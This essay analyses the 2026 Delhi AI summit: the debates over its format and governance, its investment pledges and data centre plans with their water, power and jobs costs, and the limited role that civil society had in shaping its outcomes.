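The climate comparison weakens Chatham House's case against large summits. Climate conferences bring together almost every government and tens of thousands of other people, yet the 2015 conference produced the Paris Agreement. They also have a treaty and a permanent secretariat, and officials negotiate between sessions. The AI summits have no treaty, and each host chooses a new theme, which would make progress difficult even at a small summit.

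Singh and colleagues give a more positive account of the safety debate, in which early alarm about existential threats "gradually matured" into discussion of how to make AI secure, reliable and trustworthy. Much of the change they describe took place outside the summits. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris meeting. In June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that November the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act to cut bureaucracy and promote innovation. The shift was therefore well under way before India's summit, and the summit's size cannot explain these earlier changes.

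"Matured" is still a generous word for what happened to the declarations. The renamed institutes still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the Delhi text commits no government to doing so. Singh and colleagues are more convincing when they credit India with making the spread of AI, and its use for development, a legitimate subject in its own right, when it had previously seemed like something to discuss after governments had dealt with safety. India's priorities appear not to have changed since. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (October 2026), analysts say that wider adoption and its consequences concern India more immediately than a slowdown at the frontier.

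### What a broad summit is worth

Chatham House conceded, citing other experts on AI governance, that an imperfect summit is better than none. This view has some merit, since thirteen AI developers made promises in Delhi that they probably would not have made together without a public event on a set date.

The other reply is that a broad summit gives poorer countries a seat they lack in small meetings. DFRLab credits Delhi with putting African, Latin American and Asian countries at the centre of the conversation, where they shaped its tone "if not yet the substance". Research ICT Africa agrees that the signatories were more representative than before, but calls their commitments on governance minimal and "operationally thin". It places 75% of the signatories in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, which adds up to 110%. The EU's 27 members and the four G7 countries outside the EU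 make up about a third of the list, so the southern share is two-thirds at most.

### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The UN offered an even broader forum, open to all 193 member states, when it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. The Delhi declaration mentions neither this forum nor the UN's scientific panel. DFRLab found the omission striking and feared that such parallel efforts would develop in isolation.

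Much as Chatham House would have predicted, the Dialogue ended with general calls for an inclusive and collaborative system, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Its co-chairs later published a summary of the discussion. The United States took part at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office. Some participants in the Brookings dialogue still saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The UN General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

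The preparations for the Geneva meeting were more informative than the meeting itself. Over six months, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups put safety first. Governments tend to ask for the shift from safety to impact when they are widely consulted, so neither India nor industry simply imposed it. A series of small expert meetings could easily miss this preference.

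The scientific panel is better evidence for Chatham House's side. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations, and they produced their first report in three months. They found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, leads its account with the panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace. But the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Governments therefore received a shared assessment from a small expert group, but no proposal that they could scale up.

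### The Swiss summit and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* gives the dates as 21 and 22 June and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to keep that use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

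The Geneva summit is planned for two days with two priorities, compared with Delhi's six days and seven chakras. But the priorities are broad enough to cover nearly any topic, and the guest list in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) includes governments, international organisations, universities, business and civil society. This is a tidier version of the same format, and it doesn't follow Chatham House's advice. Some of the plans respond to complaints about Delhi, though. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss government expects the event to cost nearly six million francs and says sponsors must have no influence on it. The minister Albert Rösti said in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) that the government also wants to press for developing countries' participation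 and for governance that works in practice.

Singh and colleagues made the more concrete suggestion that the Swiss summit discuss an institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to audit AI models independently. Developing countries and startups could then use evaluations that only large companies and a few state institutes can currently afford. In August the Swiss government chose a former head of CERN, Fabiola Gianotti, to run the summit, though neither of its two priorities mentions such an institution.

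Britain's plan is closer to what Chatham House had in mind. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

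- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A technical body would prepare the proposals and a fairly small group that includes the United States, China and India would discuss them, which is very nearly splintering to scale. The plan also puts loss of control back at the top of an international agenda nine months after Delhi. Sinha's "logical conclusion" was therefore not final, and Singh and colleagues may have been too confident that Delhi's new direction would be difficult to reverse.

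The compact is still a proposal, however, and it faces the obstacle that Chatham House identified in February. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China on board. The American delegation in Delhi had rejected global governance of AI outright. In October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers. That would not require American or Chinese consent, but it would leave out the two countries with the most powerful AI. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If either the United States or China refuses, Britain could end its presidency without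 a compact or a law.

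## Investment announcements and the data centre plan

Governments made no binding commitments in Delhi, but companies promised large investments. Nolan reported that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. By 2 March the official total was $240 billion, though neither figure means that the summit brought India $200 billion of new money. Most of the investment is meant for data centres, which house the servers that companies use to train and run AI models.

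### What the totals contain

Part of the $200 billion in data centre investment had been announced months before the summit. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026), an Associated Press report from the summit's second day, describes the sum as investment that New Delhi hopes to attract. The total includes Google's plan from October 2025, Microsoft's from December 2025 and Amazon's promise to expand its Indian business, which together come to $67.5 billion, about a third of the $200 billion.

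The $240 billion figure comes from a government statement, reproduced in Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026), that gives a different list of investments. The five sums on that list total exactly $240 billion and include Google's earlier pledge, but not Microsoft's or Amazon's.

| Company | Sum | Period | Announced before the summit? | In the official $240 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries, with its telecom arm Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | No | Yes |
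| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035 | No | Yes |
| Google | $15 billion | Five years | Yes | Yes |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | $10 billion | None given | No | Yes |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion | Five years | No | Yes |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | Yes | No |

Two Indian conglomerates account for $210 billion of the $240 billion on the official list. Excluding Google's earlier pledge, the only new foreign money on the list is $15 billion from Lightspeed and General Catalyst, American venture capital firms that mostly buy stakes in startups.

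The two-year deadline doesn't fit the pledges either. If every company in the table spent its money evenly, and Lightspeed spent its $10 billion all at once, investment in the first two years would total roughly $90 billion. Vaishnaw's figure may include other investors, but they would have to supply more than half of it.

The government may also have double-counted some investment. Business Today's *From Mumbai to Jamnagar* (2026) reports that Google's $15 billion is for a campus in the port city of Visakhapatnam, which it is developing with Adani's data centre company, AdaniConneX. If Adani's $100 billion includes its share of that campus, the government has counted the same buildings twice.

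Some reports used a still larger number for Adani, a $250 billion "ecosystem". Outlook Business' *Ambani, Adani Pledge $210 Bn For India's AI Push* explains that this figure includes $150 billion of spending by others. Adani expects its own $100 billion to prompt that spending on server manufacturing, cloud platforms and supporting industries.

Ajey Lele, who reviewed the summit for the Indian news site The Wire, wrote that it was too early to tell how much of the investment would materialise. Some smaller deals on Lele's list look firmer, such as Yotta Data Services' plan to spend over $2 billion on a computing hub with Nvidia chips. Nolan also mentions a $600 million equity investment, led by Blackstone, in the Indian AI cloud startup Neysa. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) compared the $210 billion from Reliance and Adani with the more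 than $630 billion expected from American tech giants.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of HyperVault, a data centre business set up by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Tata group's IT services company. No price was given for the deal, which is part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building up computing power. Tata will build the data centres and rent capacity to OpenAI. The deal starts at 100 megawatts "with eyes on 1 gigawatt", according to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*. Data centre companies measure size by electricity, and 1 gigawatt is ten times what OpenAI had agreed to take.

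TCS also expanded a partnership with the chipmaker AMD for up to 200 megawatts of capacity, and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro announced a venture with Nvidia. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said India was now its second-largest market. American AI companies clearly want Indian customers, which gives them a reason to put servers there with or without a summit.

Microsoft's announcement made its investment in India sound larger than it was. The company said it was on pace to invest $50 billion by 2030 across the whole Global South. Its president, Brad Smith, said India was "one of the largest" destinations, but the only amount specified for India was the $17.5 billion announced in December.

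Google had also already announced most of what it presented. Sundar Pichai repeated the Visakhapatnam plan and announced new undersea cable routes between India and the United States. Google added a $30 million challenge for AI in government, a $30 million fund for AI in science and a climate technology centre with the Indian government. The challenge and the fund together equal 0.4% of the earlier Visakhapatnam pledge.

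### Pax Silica

India also joined Pax Silica during the summit. This US-led group, which already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, aims to secure its members' supply of computer chips. Chip production depends on mines and refineries, a few makers of very specialised machines, and factories mostly in East Asia. A government that controls one of these stages can hold up all the later ones, as China has shown with rare earths. Pax Silica's members are trying to build supply chains and advanced factories among themselves, partly to counter China's AI efforts.

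Nolan calls India's entry good for the United States and a sign of much warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. India has an interest too, since the data centres need chips that it can't make.

Membership in Pax Silica fits awkwardly with AI sovereignty. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes India as wanting to be a counterweight to both the United States and China. Membership reduces India's exposure to China but increases its exposure to the United States, whose delegation's idea of sovereignty was for countries to build on American technology. In his keynote, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital that relies on AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button", which a foreign supplier could withhold.

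### The Down To Earth column

Latha Jishnu's column in Down To Earth made the fullest case against the data centre plan. Jishnu wrote that the summit delivered a "trademark Modi acronym", MANAV, and a "disastrous business plan" to host the world's data, and that the two contradict each other. MANAV puts human welfare first, but Jishnu thinks the data centres will use up water and power that Indians need while doing little for them.

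Jishnu's column opens with a possible loss of 2.7 million jobs to AI, based on an October 2025 forecast by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. If the government failed to act, NITI Aayog forecast, employment in technology services could fall from between 7.5 and 8 million to 6 million by 2031, and customer service jobs could fall from between 2 and 2.5 million to 1.8 million. The 2.7 million figure is the sum of the two worst cases; the best cases add up to 1.7 million. The column also says that technology services employ 13% of India's total workforce. That can't be right, because 8 million is 13% of only about 60 million people, and India has several hundred million workers. The figure may be a share of formal employment.

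NITI Aayog wanted a national "AI Talent Mission" to retrain people, and warned that AI was moving faster than policy and teaching could adapt. It also found that India was falling behind in research, as its share of granted AI patents fell from 8–10% in 2010 to under 5% in 2023. Jishnu doubts that anyone can fix these problems in five years, and suspects that the government turned to data centres because they were its best chance of getting a foothold in AI.

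Data centres would not replace the lost jobs, because they take many people to build but few to run. HyperVault's plan for a campus in Hyderabad, announced in September, supports Jishnu's argument. The company promised "several thousand direct and indirect jobs" from an investment of up to 700 billion rupees ($7.4 billion). If that means 5,000 jobs, India would need 300 such campuses to make up for even the lower estimate of job losses in technology services.

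Jishnu's other main argument is that the data centres will not bring technology. Google, Amazon and Microsoft "do not share data or technology", so hosting their data centres won't teach India to build chips or a leading language model. Jishnu thinks Sarvam AI, the Indian company closest to having such a model, failed to excite anybody at the summit. Other Indian commentators agreed that hosting data centres is different from developing AI. The Core, a business news site, saw "some delusion in policymaking circles" that having plenty of data centres would give India plenty of AI capability. *Beyond the Data Centre Boom*, published by the Delhi think tank IMPRI, points out that millions of Indians wear fitness trackers, yet nobody in India has a way to collect the readings and spot illness early. Storing foreigners' data would not change that. IMPRI wants India to have its own models partly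 for military uses, such as controlling swarms of drones.

Jishnu goes too far in calling data centres "irrelevant" to the pursuit of an Indian model, since nobody can train a large model without one. Whether a data centre helps that pursuit depends largely on who uses it. One that rents its chips to Sarvam helps, while one that Google builds for its own use doesn't.

### Water and power

According to Jishnu, a 100-megawatt data centre can consume over 2 million litres of water a day. Google's 243-hectare Visakhapatnam site has ten times that capacity, at 1 gigawatt, so it would need about 20 million litres a day if water use rises in proportion. India's planning norm for city water supply is 135 litres per person per day, so that amount would supply roughly 150,000 people.

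Two million litres a day is a reasonable figure for a 100-megawatt data centre cooled by evaporation. Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and a site of that size at full power gives off 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Each litre of water that evaporates carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. Two million litres would therefore remove a little over half the heat, and the rest would go into the outside air.

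Water use need not rise in proportion to size, however, because some designs evaporate very little. A closed loop recirculates the same liquid past the chips and releases its heat into the air through radiators, much as a car does. This takes hardly any fresh water but more electricity for fans, and also for refrigeration in an Indian summer, when the air may be hardly cooler than the liquid. A "liquid-cooled" data centre may still evaporate water to release heat outdoors, since the term only describes how heat leaves the chips.

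Coastal data centres can use seawater for cooling. Reliance and Meta agreed in June to develop a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat that will use renewable energy and desalinated seawater for cooling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026). At Jishnu's rate, it would need about 3.4 million litres a day. Desalinating that much takes roughly 12 megawatt-hours, only 0.3% of the electricity the site would use in a day at full power, though the operators would have to dispose of the leftover brine. Google could do the same at Visakhapatnam, which is also on the coast, but Hyderabad is far inland.

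HyperVault promises "water-neutral design principles" for Hyderabad. Companies generally use "water-neutral" to mean that they save or replace as much water as they consume. They sometimes do this in another place, so wells near the data centre could still run dry. Stan (2026), in *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*, contrasts this promise with the EU's rules, which require data centres to report their water use every year. Annual figures for the Hyderabad site would let outsiders check HyperVault's claim.

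Jishnu warns that data centres will need 2.5 gigawatts of electricity by 2027, that India still relies on coal, and that people should prepare for severe disruption to the grid. More than half of India's districts are at high risk from extreme heat, and data centres there would need more power for cooling. The carbon argument is sound because, although Adani and Meta both promise renewable power, servers run all night, and without a lot of storage much of the night-time supply will come from coal. The grid warning seems overstated for the country as a whole, since 2.5 gigawatts is about 1% of India's peak demand, which passed 250 gigawatts in 2024. It is more convincing for a single city that has to supply a gigawatt to one customer.

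People friendlier to the summit shared some of these worries. Singh and colleagues' Carnegie India collection included Adarsh Ranjan's essay "The Resource Cost of India's Data Center Expansion." According to Digital Watch's *Powering AI* (2026), Raghav Chandra argued at a Friday session of the summit that energy, rather than algorithms or chips, was the greatest constraint on AI's future. The New Delhi Declaration addressed these worries only in a sentence on the importance of energy efficiency.

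### The charge that the summit was a trade fair

The size of the pledges fed a complaint that the summit had become a trade show. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* called it an "all-purpose trade show", with halls of medical diagnostic tools and farming platforms, and hotel rooms near $6,000 a night. TIME called both the Delhi and Paris summits a "trade fair". Some policymakers told Nolan that Delhi continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris.

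Calling the summit a trade fair is accurate for part of the week, because the organisers held one in the middle of it. The government disputed the description only in part. "This is not a trade fair alone," the Press Information Bureau wrote, calling the summit a platform that would shape how countries govern and use AI.

The summit's declaration called for spreading AI's resources more widely, but BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, argued that the week's biggest announcements were about who would build more of the same concentrated infrastructure. "Strip away the Sanskrit, and what remains is capex," it wrote, meaning spending on buildings and equipment. It also found it odd that India had measured responsible AI with a Guinness World Record for 250,946 pledges in 24 hours, in a campaign sponsored by the chipmaker Intel.

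*The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by the AI policy group Fathom, says the hosts chose to focus on investment and on giving everyone a platform, and gave up ambition on governance in return, though it also credits the summit with some successes. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald is harsher, accusing India of showing off its "billionaire elites" and its appeal to investors. *India's AI Summit*, by the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies, compares the partnerships between governments and Big Tech to the deals at climate summits, where companies also talk of public benefit.

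The deals probably did not prevent India from getting a better declaration, because officials had settled the text before the summit began. But the deals did not require a summit of governments, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all made their largest promises to India without one.

### The case for the investment

The government's best answer to Jishnu is a much smaller programme than the ones that made headlines. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government runs a shared facility with more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Startups, researchers and public bodies can use them without buying their own. At the summit, the government promised to add 20,000 GPUs within weeks. Vaishnaw told Roy that AI "must not become exclusive".

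This addresses the lack of domestic computing capacity, but on a modest scale. Including servers and cooling, 58,000 recent GPUs would draw roughly 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power planned for Google's campus.

The state is also backing models trained on Indian languages and local material. Vaishnaw said some of them met global benchmarks and rivalled widely used models at certain tasks. That is a narrower claim than having a leading model, and it can be true even if Jishnu is right that Sarvam impressed nobody. For example, a model could be the best available in Odia without leading the world overall. Despite its criticism, the Balanced Economy Project thought Indian models running on Indian cloud services could be a fairer path than relying on American firms, provided India worked with other countries.

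Jeet Adani, an executive director of the Adani Group, defended the large campuses on grounds of sovereignty, saying that India had to design its own AI infrastructure and not depend on imports. Adani has an obvious interest in making this argument, but Indian ownership of the land, buildings and power supply still has some value in a dispute with a foreign company, even if the chips come from abroad.

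Tax revenue is the weakest part of the case for the data centres. The government has offered incentives including tax holidays until 2047 and cheap long-term loans for developers, according to Prokerala's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026). AI servers last perhaps five years, so a company could replace its equipment four times before the holiday ends. The state can still tax wages, construction and suppliers, but much of that income will end when construction does. *The Economist* similarly wrote of the boom that "the benefits may prove temporary", as quoted in ThePrint's *Optimism, with caution*.

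### What had come of the pledges by late 2026

By the autumn, several projects announced in speeches had a site or a contract. Companies gave details of projects between June and September, but none of the four largest was described as open.

| Project | Size | Cost | Who it is for | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and AdaniConneX, Visakhapatnam | About 1 gigawatt | $15 billion | Google | Planned (June) |
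| Reliance and Meta, Jamnagar | 168 megawatts | Not given | Meta | Agreement (June) |
| HCLTech and Sarvam, Odisha | Not given | $4.4 billion | HCLTech's AI business, with Sarvam | Planned (July) |
| HyperVault, Hyderabad | Up to 1 gigawatt | Up to $7.4 billion | AI developers and large cloud companies | Land secured (September) |

The Hyderabad project is the most likely site for a larger OpenAI deal, but The Pioneer's *TCS's HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) does not name a tenant. HyperVault has 264 acres and will build in phases as customers ask for space, so "up to 1 gigawatt" is a maximum that the project may not reach. The costs in the table are hard to compare. Adani's plan works out at $20 billion per gigawatt and HyperVault's at $7.4 billion, probably because the lower figure excludes chips.

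The list of users mostly supports Jishnu's argument. Jamnagar will be Meta's first made-to-order data centre in India and will serve the company's global AI infrastructure, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta‑Reliance Partner To Build AI Data Centre In Gujarat's Jamnagar*. In October the Hindi newspaper Patrika was still asking whether India would own the technology or become a digital back office for foreign firms. The exception is in Odisha, where the IT company HCLTech plans its first AI data centre in a "Sovereign AI Park" with Sarvam and the state government, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center*. A data centre like this could help an Indian company build models.

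There is real demand for the data centres. The property firm JLL found that customers took up 101 megawatts in the first half of 2026, more than the 85 megawatts that developers delivered, and that only 2.8% of capacity was empty. Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) reports these figures and JLL's forecast that India's capacity will grow from 1.6 gigawatts in June 2026 to 6 gigawatts by 2029, at a cost of about $110 billion. Even under this optimistic forecast, developers would spend only about half of the $200 billion, and over a longer period. To reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2029, they would have to deliver about 630 megawatts every six months, more than seven times what they delivered in the first half of 2026. If they continued at the first-half 2026 rate, India would have about 2.2 gigawatts by then.

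## Civil society's place at the summit

The companies that made the data centre pledges had their own meeting with Modi in Delhi, the CEO Roundtable, but unions, rights groups and the people who will live beside the data centres had no equivalent. Gupta pointed this out the day before the summit opened, and over the next two months several other critics complained that the organisers had given civil society only a marginal role.

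Critics of civil society's role at the summit often conflate entry to the venue, a place on a panel, and influence over what governments and companies signed. The Delhi summit was far more open than earlier summits for most of the week, and civil society had a place on many panels. There is much less evidence that civil society influenced the signed texts.

### Entry to the venue

Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, praised the decision to admit the public, according to Alanoca and Okolo. In *Dreams and Realities in Modi’s AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Maya Indira Ganesh describes sitting beside young people who recorded entire panels on their phones, took furious notes and asked the speakers for selfies. Tata Consultancy Services brought 1,553 rural women for a training programme. Few of these people represented an organisation, but hardly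 any of them would have been admitted to the summit at Bletchley Park.

Other hosts have not followed India's example. Ireland held an invitation-only AI summit in Dublin in October while chairing talks on "simplifying" the EU's digital rules. Carolan (2026) reported in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots.

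The Delhi summit was less open on Thursday 19 February, when Modi, the visiting leaders and the chief executives spoke. Hickok and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press on 17 March, say the organisers did not allow civil society to attend that day. Nelson made much the same complaint. Both accounts come from critics, but the exclusion is hardly in doubt, because the organisers had closed the venue to ordinary visitors. Security would justify keeping a large crowd away from twenty world leaders, but it doesn't explain why the organisers admitted the heads of AI companies and not a few dozen people from unions and rights groups.

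In January the AI Now Institute complained that only a "vanishingly small minority" of civil society got into the closed second days of previous summits. If Hickok and colleagues are right that nobody from civil society got in on the Thursday, Delhi may have been the least open summit of the series on its most important day, although it was the most open for most of the week.

The date and the cost kept other people away. The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which Nelson said had physically excluded important participants. Small organisations also had to pay for flights and hotels. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, worked with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi to support travel for about fifty people, mostly from the Global South.

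### Gupta's count of the programme

The best-known figures on who ran the sessions come from Gupta's article of 15 February, which analyses 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them (roughly 320), and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35% (roughly 280), leaving about 200 for everyone else.

Gupta sorted the events by organiser. His government group includes central bodies like MeitY and the IT departments of states such as Goa, Odisha and Telangana. His business group includes large technology firms, startups and chambers of commerce. The article doesn't list the events, explain the sorting rules or give a separate figure for civil society. The remaining quarter presumably includes foreign governments, UN agencies and some universities, so civil society probably ran well under a quarter of the events by itself. It may also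 have helped with some of the government's 40%.

Many events would be hard to classify. GNI and the Delhi law centre ran a large convening on 17 February with Google and Amazon among the sponsors. The centre belongs to a public university, and Gupta describes the government's power over the agenda as including "aligned technical and academic institutions". Depending on the classification rule, this event could count as government, business or neither, although civil society was the largest group attending. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian non-profit, also contributed to a session on shared AI resources with Meta and the Indian data firm Factly.

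The government advertised just over 500 sessions, fewer than the Internet Freedom Foundation counted. According to Sinha, the foundation's analysis also covered side events. Ganesh puts the number of side events at 300, which would bring the total to about 800. If side events explain the difference, Gupta's percentages may understate how far government and business dominated the official programme, because civil society held many of its own meetings as side events.

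Gupta uses the count mainly to show who set the agenda, and it is decent evidence of that. It is poor evidence that civil society was absent, because it does not record who spoke, how many people listened or what anyone said. A workshop for a dozen people counts as much as a plenary. Gupta also gives no matching figures for Paris or Bletchley, so the count cannot show that Delhi was worse. It was made before the summit, so it does not include any late changes.

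Gupta also ran a keyword check, which he calls "rough", and found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" were common in the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. Titles are weak evidence, because a panel called "AI for Growth" could still discuss job losses. He makes a better argument from the official timetable, which had a Leaders' Plenary and a CEO Roundtable but no civil society plenary with comparable access to heads of state.

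### Places on the panels

Civil society groups spoke at the main venue, Bharat Mandapam. A programme from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data lists a session in a meeting room there, run by the Global Center on AI Governance with the software company SAS, on how developing countries could "recode the AI economy". The Digital Empowerment Foundation led a session on preventing AI in public services from causing "mass exclusion", a problem Amnesty had documented in Telangana.

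The organisers gave some civil society speakers poor slots. Nelson made her criticisms on what Alanoca and Okolo call the summit's only women-only panel, alongside Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*. The panel was the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Hickok and colleagues contrast this sort of inclusion with the picture most people will remember from the week, in which Modi holds hands with a row of mostly American technology executives, all men.

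People disagree about how much the sessions dealt with harm. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, found in *India AI Summit* (2026) that job losses, exclusion from welfare, the treatment of data workers and the effects of data centres on health were marginal or absent across more than 500 sessions. Speakers who discussed "responsible AI" kept to general aspirations and avoided discussing duties such as assessing a system's effects beforehand or compensating the people it harms. Several sessions covered drones and other military uses without referring to the growing body of work on applying humanitarian law to them.

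Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, viewed the summit more favourably. Its paper *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) rejects the charge that safety had disappeared. It describes discussions of bias, online safety, language, inclusion and jobs, all areas where evidence of harm already exists. Participants also seemed less enamoured of large technology companies than at earlier summits, and most agreed that a few firms should not control AI. Mozilla still wrote that many of the top sessions were "reserved for the few", and that market concentration remained an obvious problem that people avoided discussing.

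Both accounts could be right. IHRB was judging the whole agenda, while Mozilla was reporting one person's packed week, which included side events. Delhi had enough events on AI's present harms to fill several days, but a visitor who didn't seek them out might have heard very little about the subject.

### The fringe events

Much of the discussion that critics wanted took place at events around the summit. On the opening Monday, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Delhi law centre held a forum of close to 300 academics and civil society participants, with short talks and strategy sessions. GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* calls it the largest gathering focused on civil society alongside the summit, and says the critical conversations held there were largely absent from the main proceedings.

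More than 400 people from over 55 countries came to the convening the next day. GNI's breakdown by sector covers 360 of them, including 144 from civil society, 55 from foundations, 46 from governments and 37 from companies. Although the event emphasised the Global South, more people came from North America (about 71) than from either Africa (56) or Latin America (21).

The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) met all day on Wednesday 18 February at the India International Center, a few kilometres from the main venue. It is about how people affected by an AI system can help design and govern it. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and the British group Connected by Data led it with a broad group of researchers. According to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRS*, the first edition was an independent side event of the Paris summit.

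UNESCO had organised a related session at the Taj Mahal hotel the evening before. IT for Change's *Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS)* says that civil society groups from several regions compared how they involve affected communities. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, also held a discussion with the Australian government on what "public" should mean in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data that India promotes abroad.

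Ganesh, who attended PAIRS, wished it were not a fringe event. She thought many people at the main venue would have been interested in research on participation and accountability, though she also saw some value in "resolutely and politely ignoring the hype". Alanoca and Okolo have noticed that as the official summits narrow their focus, the events outside them are becoming regular meeting places for people who work on AI ethics and safety. These events give them a continuity that the summits lack, but also let a host point to a lively week of debate without having to present any of it to ministers.

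The summit and its fringe were not clearly separate, however. Alanoca and Okolo count the GNI convening among the events outside the main programme, but India had recognised it as an official satellite event, and 46 of its participants came from governments.

### Influence on the texts

In its call for proposals, IndiaAI invited non-profits, think tanks and civil society groups to host pre-summit events, and said that hosts could help shape the summit's "deliberations and outcomes". The concrete benefits it offered were official co-branding and visibility. The government also set up working groups and expert engagement groups, for which Hickok and colleagues give it credit.

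GNI has the best-documented claim to have influenced the summit's outcomes. From March 2025, GNI and the law centre pressed the Indian government to include civil society and academics. They held seven events before the summit, four of them officially accredited, and contributed to two expert engagement groups. GNI says this work helped shape the companies' voluntary commitment on under-represented languages.

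That is GNI's own account of its success, and GNI does not say which words changed. The companies already had commercial reasons to care about Indian languages. But the claim is modest and quite plausible, and it concerns only the companies' pledge.

The declaration was much harder to influence because officials had settled its text before the summit opened. Civil society groups that arrived in Delhi that week were too late to change it, and seats at Thursday's ceremony would not have helped. The exclusion on the leaders' day was a snub and deprived people of a chance to meet ministers, but it cannot explain why the declaration leaves out human rights.

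Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. They write that organisers at Delhi set the terms of civil society's inclusion without negotiating them.

Open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt, may be an exception. Mozilla recalls that people at the Bletchley summit vilified open source as a security risk. Opinion had begun to shift by Paris, and the Delhi declaration mentions it favourably. Groups such as Mozilla argued for that change for years, as did companies that release open models, and Modi called for developers to share their code. Civil society seems to have the best chance of getting its words into a text when the host and part of the industry already agree with it.

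Gupta expected any declaration in Delhi to have little effect in India, whoever helped to write it, and cited the G20 summit that India hosted in 2023. Governments at that summit adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. But in the same period India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency activists, fundamentally weakens the right to information.

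### Bletchley, Paris and the proposals for change

Hickok and colleagues see gradual progress in civil society's participation across the summits. Its role at Bletchley was limited. Paris had a steering committee and working groups with members from several sectors, but their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted. Delhi added accredited events beforehand, civil society sessions in the main programme and public entry. At each summit, though, officials made decisions separately from the people who discussed them on panels.

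The authors blame this mainly on how the summit series works. It has no secretariat, so every host starts again and civil society finds out late what it can attend. Nobody checks whether earlier promises were kept, and submissions have no standard route to the people drafting the outcome. The authors also worry that fewer people from the Global South will come when the summit moves back to Europe.

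They want future hosts to use "mingled tracks", where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, the brief behind the article, has more practical suggestions:

- Publish a calendar of consultations and keep all written submissions in one public place.
- Give outsiders a defined part in drafting, through working groups, a steering committee or expert advisers.
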